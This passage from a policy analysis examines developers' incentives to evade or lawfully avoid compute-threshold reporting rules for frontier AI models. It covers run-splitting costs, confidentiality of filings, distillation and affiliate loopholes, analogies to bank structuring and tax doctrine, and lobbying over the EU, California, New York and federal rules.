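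But a developer that wants to avoid paperwork could also train in one place and simply leave the model out of its reports. Splitting would help only by hiding the omission. It lowers p, the chance of detection in the deterrence condition, so it is worth doing only if p × L falls by more than the cost of splitting.

Suppose splitting a run would reduce the chance of detection from 40% to 20%. Spending $25 million on it would make sense only if discovery would cost the developer more than $125 million. Spending $1 billion would make sense only if that loss exceeded $5 billion. So a company that expected only a small fine would have little reason to pay much to split a run, even if it had decided to break the rule.

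### What a month's delay is worth

Reporting could cost a developer much more if it held up a release. Developers do not publish what a month's delay would cost them, so any estimate depends on assumptions. Take a company with revenue of $10 billion a year. Its new flagship model would raise revenue by 20%, and the company would keep half of the increase after paying to run the model for customers. A rival will match the model on a fixed date, so the company cannot recover a month lost at the start:

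value of one month = $10 billion × 0.20 × 0.50 ÷ 12 ≈ $83 million

The loss grows in proportion to revenue, so a company with five times the revenue would lose about $417 million. The timing of the rival's release matters more. If the company's advantage would last a year whenever it began, a delay would only postpone $1 billion of earnings. At a 10% annual cost of capital, postponing them for a month would cost about $8 million.

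With the $83 million figure, a developer could recover the cost of splitting a run if it avoided a long enough delay. The length of delay needed depends on whether the developer adds chips to finish on time or uses the same chips for longer. The table assumes that the run would take 90 days in one place.

| Overhead | Delay it must avoid if it adds chips | Extra training time with the same chips | Delay it must avoid with the same chips |
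|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 days | 4.5 days | 14 days |
| 30% | 55 days | 27 days | 82 days |
| 200% | 365 days | 180 days | 545 days |

In the last row, training with the same chips would take 270 days, about twice the four and a half months after which Rahman estimates that a competitor that started later could finish first. Splitting would therefore cause the delay that the developer wanted to avoid. With a 5% overhead, however, avoiding two weeks of delay would make up for the extra time.

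Few provisions in the current laws would delay a release even that long. The EU's notification and the state reports do not require a regulator's approval. California's transparency report is due by the time of release, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the same deadline in New York for new and substantially modified models. A developer can write most of the report while the model is training.

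Safety testing could take longer. The Future Society expected the extra internal tests for a 10^26 FLOP model to occupy a team for 5.3 months. The team's salaries would come to €644,000, but if all the testing had to happen between training and release, the delay would cost about $444 million on the assumptions above. However, developers can run some tests during training, and they run many of them without being legally required to. The law therefore probably causes a much shorter delay, although there is no public measurement of it.

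Avoiding the restrictions in the Code of Practice could be worth far more to a developer than avoiding paperwork. Signatories must complete a full assessment of systemic risk before they put a model on the market, according to the law firm Kennedys. AI Frontiers adds that they must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and stay below that level. If a model exceeded it, the developer would have to make the model safer before releasing it. In the example, keeping the model off the market for a year would cost $1 billion, as much as the 200% overhead.

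Some American proposals would have imposed such restrictions directly. SB 1047 would have prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and the earlier version of the RAISE Act that Rinehart examined had a similar rule. The laws California and New York now have include neither restriction. They do require publication, though, and a developer that feared this would help its rivals might want to avoid it even if it caused no delay.

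### Developers that already have a regulated model

Hiding one run saves a company less if it already has a model above the threshold. Kennedys says the framework required by the Code of Practice should cover all of a signatory's models, including those in development. The company must maintain that framework whether or not it reports the new model. California's law likewise requires one framework from each large developer and a shorter report for each model.

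The Future Society's figures give a rough idea of how much a company could still save by hiding a model. For a 10^26 FLOP model, the estimated compliance cost falls from €1.41 million to €1.08 million after excluding the quality management system, which the company already has. If the company would do the internal testing anyway, it saves only about €440,000 on outside evaluation and documentation. A 5% overhead on a $500 million run would cost about 50 times as much. The company could still gain from avoiding a delay, but only for the hidden model.

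A company that has filed before may also have to make a false statement to hide a later run. Under the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, a company that had reported a large model would have had to file every quarter until it had confirmed seven times in a row that it had no further activity to report. Current laws do not include this rule.

Most large developers are probably in this position already. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* estimated that the Code's safety chapter applied to between 5 and 15 companies worldwide. A company crossing a compute threshold for the first time would save more by hiding the run, because it has not yet set up a framework or the procedures behind it. But in California and New York, such a company would avoid only the lighter duties if its revenue were below the revenue threshold.

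## Fear that reported information will reach competitors

Even a report that costs little to prepare could lose a developer money if it helped a rival, a loss that accounting researchers call a proprietary cost. No compute reporting rule now in force requires developers to publish their training compute, so the main danger for that figure is a leak from the regulator. Developers must publish some other information. The EU, for example, requires a summary of training data, though the authorities dropped several planned items after companies objected.

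### What a rival could learn

A compute total gives a rival a rough idea of what a model cost and how large it is. Suppose a rival learned that a model took 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the sample figure from the EU guidelines, and that its developer used 15 trillion tokens. Rearranging the formula for training compute gives:

parameters ≈ 2.3 × 10^25 ÷ (6 × 1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 256 billion

This estimate would probably be too high, because the EU total covers more than pre-training. The rival could also compare the model with others that used similar compute. If it performed much better, the rival could infer that the developer had probably found better methods, but could not tell from the total what they were.

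The developer's methods would be more useful to a rival, which could copy its data mix or reinforcement learning setup. If the rival knew the data sources, it could license the same archives or scrape the same websites. If it knew when the next model was due, it could cut prices or bring forward its own release.

Under EU rules, providers give sensitive details to authorities in confidence, other details to companies that build on the model, and a summary of the training data to the public (Margoni and King, 2026). The documentation for authorities covers training methods, design choices, data and compute (AI Act, Annex XI).

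| Information | What EU authorities can obtain in confidence | What developers must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Total in FLOP | Nothing |
| Data sources | Technical documentation | EU summary of training content |
| Training methods | Technical documentation | Only limited details of data processing, in the EU summary |
| Timing of the next model | Notification, possibly before training starts | Release date, in California's transparency report and the EU summary |

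The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have revealed more about timing. A company filing on 15 April would have had to report any training run above 10^26 operations that it planned for the period up to 15 October.

### Protection for confidential filings

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to keep the information they obtain confidential. According to the European Commission's page on *Recital 167*, an explanatory passage in the Act, everyone involved in applying the Act should protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

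Margoni and King point out that this protection is subject to the EU Trade Secrets Directive's exceptions for lawful disclosure and the public interest. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, while respecting trade secrets. Rivals could infer from a model's presence on the list that it had probably passed 10^25 FLOP, but not by how much.

A critic writing for Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies too much. According to the critic, regulators may disclose information only where "strictly necessary", which the Act does not define, while a company can often obstruct access just by asserting confidentiality. If so, a developer worried about secrecy has less reason to lie, because it can resist disclosure openly.

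Resistance is also risky, however. According to Mondaq, the Commission can demand documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance, and can fine a provider for an incomplete or misleading answer. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, dates the first such requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, five days earlier than Mondaq does. Mätzler describes supervision before that date as very cooperative.

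California lets developers redact their published safety frameworks and transparency reports where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The statute, which AGORA reproduces, requires them to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and to keep the unredacted information for five years. Martinez notes that the right to redact covers only published documents. Developers often hold other companies' information under non-disclosure agreements, so they may have to reconcile those agreements with what they send to the state.

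Unpublished reports have other protections. California's Office of Emergency Services must let only staff with a specific need see the summaries of risk from internal use. The California Public Records Act, which lets people request state documents, does not cover these summaries, incident reports or whistleblower reports. The office or the attorney general may still send incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. They must first "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets.

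### Objections to the 2024 federal proposal

The Commerce Department acknowledged in the Federal Register that the information it wanted was "extremely sensitive". It proposed to treat every filing as confidential under the Defense Production Act, which forbids disclosure unless the President decides that withholding the information is contrary to the national defence. Yet it planned to receive the notifications by email and invited comments on how to collect and store the data.

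Trade associations wanted stronger protection. In *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), CCIA asked for, among other things, an explicit exemption from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets people request federal records. It also asked the department to collect less data and find a safer channel than email. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce made a similar request in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), arguing that the reports would contain "highly sensitive information".

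SIIA, the software industry's association, gave more technical reasons in *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024). It cited recent breaches of government-held information and warned that emailing an encrypted attachment and its password separately is risky, because an intruder who gets into the inbox can read both messages. It proposed an isolated system with strict access controls. The concern extended beyond industry, as the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models*, which supported quarterly reporting, also recommended encrypted file sharing.

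The department never answered these objections in a final rule, leaving the confidentiality clause already in the proposal as its only response. FOIA itself exempts confidential commercial information, so the associations were largely asking for certainty about a protection they probably had.

None of the three associations asked the department to abandon compute reporting. CCIA and SIIA wanted reports once or twice a year instead of every quarter, and the Chamber wanted them once a year. CCIA and SIIA also asked for a consistent method of counting compute, based on principles from the Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading developers. Companies that regarded their compute total as a vital secret would probably have opposed reporting it at all. However, a company planning to evade the rule would be unlikely to say so in a public submission.

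### The EU's public summary of training data

Confidentiality clauses cannot protect information that firms must publish. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content, using the Commission's template, by the time it places the model on the EU market. The summary is meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights.

The European Commission received over 430 responses in its first consultation and later considered comments from 111 stakeholders, according to its *General FAQ*. The European AI Office's *Template for summary of training data*, a presentation from January 2025, sets out the main disagreement. Developers and industry groups warned that too much detail could cause "prejudice to AI providers' competitive advantage". They opposed disclosing individual works or web addresses, model architecture, data processing methods and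 the exact proportions of different data. Copyright holders and campaign groups wanted a list of every work. The AI Office replied that developers should "disclose the ingredients but not the secret recipe".

By July, the European Commission had moved closer to the developers' position on several points. Its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the final template.

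| | January 2025 outline | July 2025 template |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | Number of tokens or bytes | One of three ranges, the highest being over 10 trillion tokens |
| Data licensed from copyright holders | Total size for each type of content | Types of content only |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones | Names only if publicly known |
| Public datasets | Names of those above 5% of the category | Names of those above 3% for any type of content |
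| Websites the developer scraped | Top 10% of domains for each type of content | Top 10% of domains by amount of content |

The change from 5% to 3% was unfavorable to developers, who now have to name more public datasets. But the broad ranges help protect the size of a model as well as its data. In the earlier example, a rival that knew only that the developer had used more than 10 trillion tokens could infer that the model had fewer than about 383 billion parameters. With the exact number of tokens, it could have narrowed this to about 256 billion.

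The list of domains is probably the most useful part for a competitor, which could scrape the same sites. But the competitor would not learn how the developer filtered the pages or how much weight each source had in training. To guard against a form of structuring, the Commission also bars providers from splitting a public dataset into smaller pieces when they work out whether it is large enough to name.

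Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, argues in *EU Training Data Transparency* that trade secrets deserve due consideration but not "absolute deference". Developers may also have wanted secrecy for reasons other than competition. For example, they opposed disclosing their legal advice, which would help a copyright holder suing them more than a rival training a model. A developer that fears lawsuits would want to withhold its data sources even if its competitors already knew them.

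The dispute continued over the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Google announced on 30 July 2025 that it would sign, at a time when Meta was the only American technology giant to have refused (Euronews, 2025). In the announcement, Google warned that "requirements that expose trade secrets" could discourage companies from developing and releasing models in Europe, and it promised to work with the AI Office to keep the Code proportionate. Meta's refusal was lawful, but the company must still comply with the AI Act.

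### Whether secrecy is a reason to evade

A simple model of voluntary disclosure shows how proprietary costs can lead firms to stay silent. Suppose investors believe that a firm's project is worth anything from zero to $100 million, with every value equally likely. The firm can prove the true value, but only by revealing details that would cost it $10 million in lost advantage. If all firms with projects worth less than t million dollars stay silent, investors will value a silent firm at the average, t ÷ 2. A firm exactly at the cut-off gains nothing by choosing either option:

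t − 10 = t ÷ 2, so t = 20

Firms with projects worth less than $20 million therefore stay silent. If revealing the details cost $20 million, the cut-off would rise to $40 million. If it cost nothing, almost every firm would disclose, because investors would assume that silent firms had the least valuable projects.

Under a reporting law, a developer can stay silent only by breaking the law. But a confidential report costs it much less than a public one, because rivals benefit only if the report leaks:

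expected loss = chance of a leak × loss if the report leaks

Avoiding this expected loss is part of G, the gain from evasion in the deterrence condition. Suppose the company in the previous section would lose one month of its lead, worth about $83 million, if its information leaked. With a 5% chance of a leak, the expected loss would be about $4 million. The cheapest split in that section's table added $25 million to the cost of a run, so avoiding a leak would justify splitting the run only if the chance of a leak exceeded 30%, even before counting the risk of penalties.

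Whether fear of a leak would motivate a company to evade reporting depends heavily on what could leak. If a leak would make the company lose a year's lead worth $1 billion, a 2.5% chance of one would be enough. Detailed training methods might conceivably be worth that much to a rival, but a compute total rounded to two significant figures almost certainly would not be.

Rivals can also estimate compute without a leak. The Commerce Department cited tracking by Epoch AI when it concluded that its threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Rivals could still learn something new from a leaked filing, since most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, but they would gain less than if they had no estimates.

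Employees who change jobs can take more useful knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed and why a method worked. California courts generally refuse to enforce agreements that bar people from joining a competitor, although trade-secret law still forbids departing employees from taking confidential documents. Hiding a training run from a regulator would not stop employees from taking what they know to a competitor. Splitting the run among cloud providers to hide it could make secrecy harder, because some of the largest providers, including Google and Microsoft, also develop AI models.

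For most of these worries, a developer can ask for encrypted filing, redaction or broader ranges. None of these helps if the secret is that the training run exists, because even a heavily redacted notification reveals that. A developer hoping to surprise its rivals might therefore be tempted not to notify. But it needs the secrecy only until it releases the model, and it could face penalties for the missing notification long afterwards. A later filing date would meet most of its need for secrecy without that risk.

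## Where lawful avoidance ends and unlawful evasion begins

A developer can lawfully avoid a compute reporting duty by keeping a model below the threshold, even if it does so only to avoid reporting. If the model exceeds the threshold, the duty applies whatever the developer intended, so the hard part is deciding which computation counts toward the model's total.

In the EU, the line between avoidance and evasion depends largely on the European Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two dates in 2026 for guidelines on the same subject, and it is unclear whether the Commission has revised the 2025 text. The cases below use the 2025 text.

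*Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (distinct from Heim and Koessler's paper of the same title), warned that frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified one. It recommended counting by default all computation that directly updates a released model's parameters. The Commission's general rule is broader and covers all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities.

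### Five ways to arrange the work

| Arrangement | Does the EU count the compute together? | Does California? | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run spread over ten sites | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| A run paused and resumed under another account | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| A model built from a larger model's outputs | In part | Probably not | Whether the two are legally the same model; whether California counts the making of training data |
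| Work divided between affiliated companies | Yes, if one works on the other's behalf | Unclear | When an affiliate acts for another; whose compute California counts |
| A model deliberately trained just under the limit | Yes, but the total is below the limit | Yes, but the total is below the limit | How to treat estimates close to the EU limit |

Spreading a training run over ten sites does not bring a model under either threshold, because both apply to the model's total compute. Low-communication training doesn't either, because the guidelines require a developer to count the compute used to produce any weights it averages or merges.

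The answer could differ if the ten sites produced ten separate models that worked together. Harned describes an experiment in which six openly available language models drew on each other's answers and together outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o on an automated test. The researchers did not merge any weights, so the EU's merging rule would not apply. Harned thinks it is unclear how compute thresholds would apply to such a combination.

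A developer also can't lower its compute total by pausing a run and resuming it under another cloud account, since both laws count later stages along with the first. Calling the resumed run a new model would not help in the EU, where the total includes the compute used to train the weights it started from.

Pausing between stages would also not postpone the duty for a developer that had planned both. SB 53 covers a company that has used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. In the EU, a provider has two weeks to give notice from when it learns that its total will exceed the EU threshold. The developer could probably exclude the first stage's compute only by discarding the weights from that stage and starting again, which would waste the money spent on it.

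### A model built from a larger model's outputs

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The EU counts only the part of the teacher's compute used to generate non-public training data.

Suppose the teacher has 400 billion parameters and the student has 70 billion. Each trains on 15 trillion tokens, and the teacher generates 5 trillion of the student's. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the figures are:

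training the teacher = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

generating the data = 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP

training the student = 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The student's total is the sum of the last two figures, 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU threshold. But providers may also leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. The developer could therefore bring the student's total down to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP by publishing the 5 trillion tokens.

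Another passage in the guidelines seems to conflict with the rule that leaves out the teacher's compute, and the guidelines do not reconcile the two. The passage lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. It also includes a rule that all of a provider's work from pre-training onwards belongs to one model. If that rule covers distillation, a student would share the legal status of a teacher from the same developer, however little compute the student took to train.

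A developer might hope to avoid the problem by never releasing the teacher model. Harned notes that the AI Act regulates only what companies market or use in the EU, but cautions that the plan may fail because the Act also allows classification by capability. The plan may also fail under the guidelines, which say that a company places a model on the market if it uses the model internally for processes essential to a product it provides to others. The Commission has not said whether generating training data is such a process.

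In California, a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training, so a company with a teacher above 10^26 FLOP would have duties even if it kept the teacher private. It might still not have to publish a separate transparency report for the student, since SB 53 does not mention distillation and the teacher's training is not obviously a stage in the student's.

### Work divided between affiliated companies

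Outsourcing the work does not change an EU provider's compute total. A company that has another firm develop a model and places it on the market under its own name is the provider. Later work done on the provider's behalf counts as part of the same model. Two affiliates that each train part of a model and merge the weights must include the compute from both parts.

A gap appears when one company releases a model and an affiliate modifies it. Under the one-third rule, an outside company normally becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes this threshold as a general presumption within a case-by-case assessment.

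Suppose company A releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and its sister company B adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 31% of the original, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10^25. If B works on A's behalf, A must count the full total and notify the Commission. If B is independent, A's own model remains below the threshold and B is not a provider, so neither has to notify.

The guidelines treat corporate groups case by case rather than by a fixed rule, and suggest that control over the model's weights may be an important factor. Sister companies that share weights, staff and a development plan would struggle to look independent.

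If B instead added 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 37.5% of A's compute, it would pass the one-third threshold and become a provider. Because it started from A's weights, it would apparently have to count A's compute too, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. An outside company that cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute uses a fixed threshold instead of one-third, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not.

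California's SB 53 includes affiliates when it measures revenue but does not mention them when it measures compute. An affiliate is a company that controls another, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. If a parent with $2 billion in revenue performed the first 7 × 10^25 operations and a subsidiary with no revenue performed another 5 × 10^25, the subsidiary would still meet the revenue test. But the law defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person" has used or intends to use, and neither company would have reached 10^26 alone.

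The state could reply that one company trained the model on the other's behalf. It could also argue that the subsidiary must count the compute the parent used, because the statute's total covers the original training run as well as later modifications. No court appears to have ruled on either argument.

### A model trained just under the limit

Deliberately stopping below the limit is lawful in both places, but it protects a developer less in the EU. The EU presumes that models above its threshold have high-impact capabilities, but a model below it, such as one trained with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, could still match the most advanced models. Its provider would then have the duties for systemic risk, but would not have to notify the Commission, because only the compute thresholds currently trigger notification.

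California's SB 53 has no capability test. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations falls outside the law, but reinforcement learning that added 2% to that total would bring it within the law.

Near the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the difference between avoidance and evasion can depend on how honestly a company estimates its compute. With the 30% margin of error that the Commission allows, a provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25. Any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24 could likewise mean that actual use exceeded the threshold, and the guidelines do not specify how to treat a range that crosses it.

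They do require the provider's best judgement and a written record of its assumptions. A company that tried three methods and adopted the lowest result while believing another was more accurate would not meet that standard. But a regulator would need evidence of what the company believed, such as internal messages or the discarded calculations.

### More ability from less counted compute

Even a developer that counts all its compute correctly can use techniques that improve a model without adding much to the total. Pistillo and Villalobos examine four of these techniques and propose changes to the law. Since they wrote, the Commission's guidelines and SB 53 have closed some of the gaps they found.

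| Technique | Training compute it can save | Remedy they propose | Position now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extensive fine-tuning | None; it moves compute to a later stage | Count it if it exceeds 15% of the original compute | The EU and California count the developer's own fine-tuning |
| Reuse of an existing model, including distillation | Up to about 90% | Cover the new model if its teacher is above the threshold, or make the threshold ten times lower | The EU counts some data generation; SB 53 does not mention distillation |
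| Expansion of a trained model | 20% to 76% | Lower the thresholds to 5 × 10^25 FLOP in the US and 5 × 10^24 in the EU, or further | Both count each stage, but neither adjusts for the saving |
| More computation for each answer | About 99% | Convert the extra computation into training compute and add it | Neither counts it |

The 15% figure for fine-tuning comes from a published formula for how a language model's error falls as training compute grows. Pistillo and Villalobos reason that error varies by about 1% by chance, so a fall of 2% would be a reliable sign of improvement. In the formula, error is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15, so the necessary increase is:

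0.98^(−1 ÷ 0.15) ≈ 1.144

This is 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15%. By the same formula, the one-third increase in the Commission's rule for outside modifiers would reduce error by about 4%. Both thresholds would miss some important changes. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a fine-tuning method that drastically improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

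They opposed counting all fine-tuning because regulators could not follow so many small modifications. Hugging Face alone listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. That objection is weaker against the current rules. A developer that already tracks its own compute can easily add small amounts to its total, and the one-third rule keeps most outside modifiers from being classed as providers.

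The proposal to lower the threshold tenfold for reused models has weaker support, because it relies on savings near the top of the range. In one set of experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models saved 60% of compute. In another, reusing earlier reinforcement learning agents cut compute only two- to fivefold when the new agent had to surpass the old one. An EU threshold of 10^24 FLOP for every reused model would therefore cover many models whose developers had saved much less than 90%.

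Their other remedy, which covers a student whenever its teacher is above the threshold, avoids having to estimate a saving. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025, before later amendments, similarly covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. A regulator would still have to know that the teacher existed, which Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge would be difficult if the developer never released it.

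Model expansion means adding untrained parameters to a trained model and then training the larger version. If this saves 50% of the compute, a developer could use 8 × 10^24 FLOP to match a model that would normally need 1.6 × 10^25. EU providers cannot hide a total above the threshold by calling the stages separate models. But if the total is below the threshold, the law does not adjust for the method's greater efficiency.

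The fourth technique gives a finished model more computation per request, for example by having it produce many answers and select the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount can replace a roughly hundredfold increase in training compute. Under their proposal, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that used 1,000 times the usual amount per request would count as a 10^26 FLOP model.

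This would be hard to administer, since a company can change the amount after release or let customers choose it. A new setting might push a model over the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos recognise that expense also limits the technique as a means of avoidance, because the developer pays for the extra computation with every request.

Companies use all four techniques to save money or improve their products, so a company's use of them is weak evidence that it wanted to avoid regulation.

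### How bank and tax law treat deliberate avoidance

Some laws do make an arrangement's legality depend on its purpose. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 and add together transactions by or for the same person on the same business day. A customer who deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday does not trigger a report. Under 31 USC 5324, which Congress enacted in 1986, the customer still commits a crime if they split the money to evade the report, even if the money came from a lawful source.

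The US Supreme Court narrowed this offence in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). Waldemar Ratzlaf owed $160,000 to a casino in Reno, Nevada, and brought $100,000 in cash to pay part of the debt. After the casino explained the reporting rule, he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. He knew he was avoiding reports but said he did not know that dividing the transactions was illegal.

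The Court held, by five votes to four, that prosecutors had to prove he knew structuring was a crime. The law then punished only "willful" violations, and the majority observed that people may have innocent reasons for keeping deposits small, such as fear that a bank's report would attract burglars. Congress responded later that year by removing the willfulness requirement for structuring. Prosecutors must now show that a person knew of the bank's duty to report and acted to evade it, but not that the person knew structuring was a crime.

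In tax cases, courts consider a transaction's purpose as well as its effect. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), Evelyn Gregory wanted to take shares out of a company she owned without paying the tax due on a dividend. She set up a second company, moved the shares into it and dissolved it within days, calling this a corporate reorganisation. The Supreme Court accepted that taxpayers may lawfully reduce their taxes, but treated the transfer as a dividend because the new company had no business purpose.

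Courts developed this reasoning into the economic-substance doctrine, which Congress put into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine applies, a taxpayer keeps the tax benefit of a transaction only if the transaction meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer also has a substantial purpose other than reducing that tax.

Under a comparable test for compute, a developer that split training across several data centres because no single one had enough power would have a real reason for the split. A subsidiary that existed for a few weeks, used its parent's staff and chips, and did just enough of the training to keep each company below a threshold would look more like Gregory's company.

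### Whether any compute law bans acting to avoid it

Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 has a general ban on arranging training to stay below a compute threshold. SB 53 does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models. But if a company denied having such a model, the state would have to prove that the company had one before it could enforce this provision.

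The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, would assess "split architectures" as a whole to prevent circumvention, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. The guidelines concern what a system is for, not how much compute went into its models, and the Commission may still revise them.

Article 13 of the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, explicitly forbids companies from splitting up their services to circumvent its size thresholds. The AI Act has no equivalent clause for compute. EU courts do apply a general principle against abuse of law, under which a company cannot claim an advantage from artificial arrangements that defeat a rule's purpose. How that principle would apply to a training threshold is untested.

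A ban would add little for a run spread over ten sites, since the law already counts the total. It would matter more for affiliates that pass a model between them, and for cluster thresholds, where each site counts separately. If a future law set a reporting limit for cloud providers, a ban could also help against a customer who divides a job to avoid it, because that customer would be in much the same position as a bank depositor.

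A large developer with its own lawyers could rarely make a plausible claim of ignorance like Ratzlaf's. Proving purpose would be harder, since developers have ordinary reasons to split runs, reuse models and set up subsidiaries. The ban would also need an exception for developers that simply train a smaller model. Otherwise, a company that cut a planned run from 1.1 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP to avoid the EU's duties could break the law by using less compute.

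## Changing the threshold by lobbying instead of evading it

A company that can change or remove a rule through lawful lobbying has less reason to break it. Since 2024, AI developers have helped to soften several bills, mostly by persuading lawmakers to cut penalties, audits and bans on risky releases. They have hardly changed the compute threshold itself, which is 10^26 operations in SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act, the Illinois law and the main federal bill.

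The deterrence condition can take this option into account. Let B be what a rule change would be worth to a company, q the amount by which its own lobbying raises the chance of that change, and C the cost of the lobbying. The company does better by lobbying than by evading when

q × B − C > G − p × L

Suppose a softer rule would save the company $10 million a year, the higher compliance figure used earlier, for five years. A $5 million lobbying campaign would pay for itself if it raised the chance of that rule being adopted by more than 10 percentage points.

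### California's two bills

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The first version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model likely to perform as well. Start-ups and open-source developers objected that the performance test would catch cheaper models as methods improved. Wiener removed the test and limited the bill to models that also cost more than $100 million to train. This helped smaller companies, but the largest developers remained covered.

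Anthropic wanted different changes, and in July 2024 it asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and to stop the attorney general from seeking penalties before any harm had occurred. In August an Assembly committee removed the agency and restricted those penalties. Wiener said the amendments addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry. His statement is unusually direct evidence that a developer's request changed a bill.

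Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected to the size threshold, arguing that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. The three companies got the result they wanted, but academics and members of Congress had also opposed the bill, and Newsom did not attribute his decision to any of them in the message.

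Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold but much lighter duties. Shortly before passing it, legislators removed a requirement for outside audits. No public document appears to show who asked for the removal. Anthropic endorsed the bill that month. OpenAI had asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements in place of state rules. The final law accepts this only for incident reporting, and only under a federal standard that the state has approved.

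### New York's amendments

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Governor Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, removed the ban and replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. Technology trade groups and investors had campaigned against the original bill. Hochul said the changes were for consistency with California, which companies had also wanted. The timing suggests that lobbying mattered, but does not show that she would have signed the original bill without it.

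The choice between spending and revenue matters most for a new company. A developer that had spent $2 billion on training but sold nothing would have had the full duties under the 2025 version, but has only the lighter ones under the final law.

### The EU's adjustable threshold

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in 2021, had no compute threshold. Negotiators added the 10^25 threshold in December 2023. A month earlier, France, Germany and Italy had proposed leaving developers of foundation models to follow codes of conduct. The French developer Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha had also pressed for lighter rules. The final Act imposed binding duties, but the heaviest apply only to models with systemic risk. There seems to be no public evidence that a company chose the number.

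Companies can still try to change the threshold. Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission raise or lower it to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. A developer therefore has to persuade far fewer people than it would to change the Act itself. The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in July 2026, so any lobbying to raise it had not yet succeeded.

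### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of one in June 2026 and introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. In November, Trahan published an outline of further changes.

| | June draft | July bill | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with heavier duties | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Full text not released |
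| Effect on state laws | Three-year freeze on laws regulating model development | No new state duties on risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports | Only state laws weaker than the federal one give way |

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), counts later fine-tuning towards the 10^26 threshold. It has a further tier for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same three years. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office defended the spending test as a way to spare smaller innovators from red tape. The bill would also reach some companies that New York's final law treats lightly, such as one with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years. A company with no revenue would escape the heavier duties under both the bill and New York's law.

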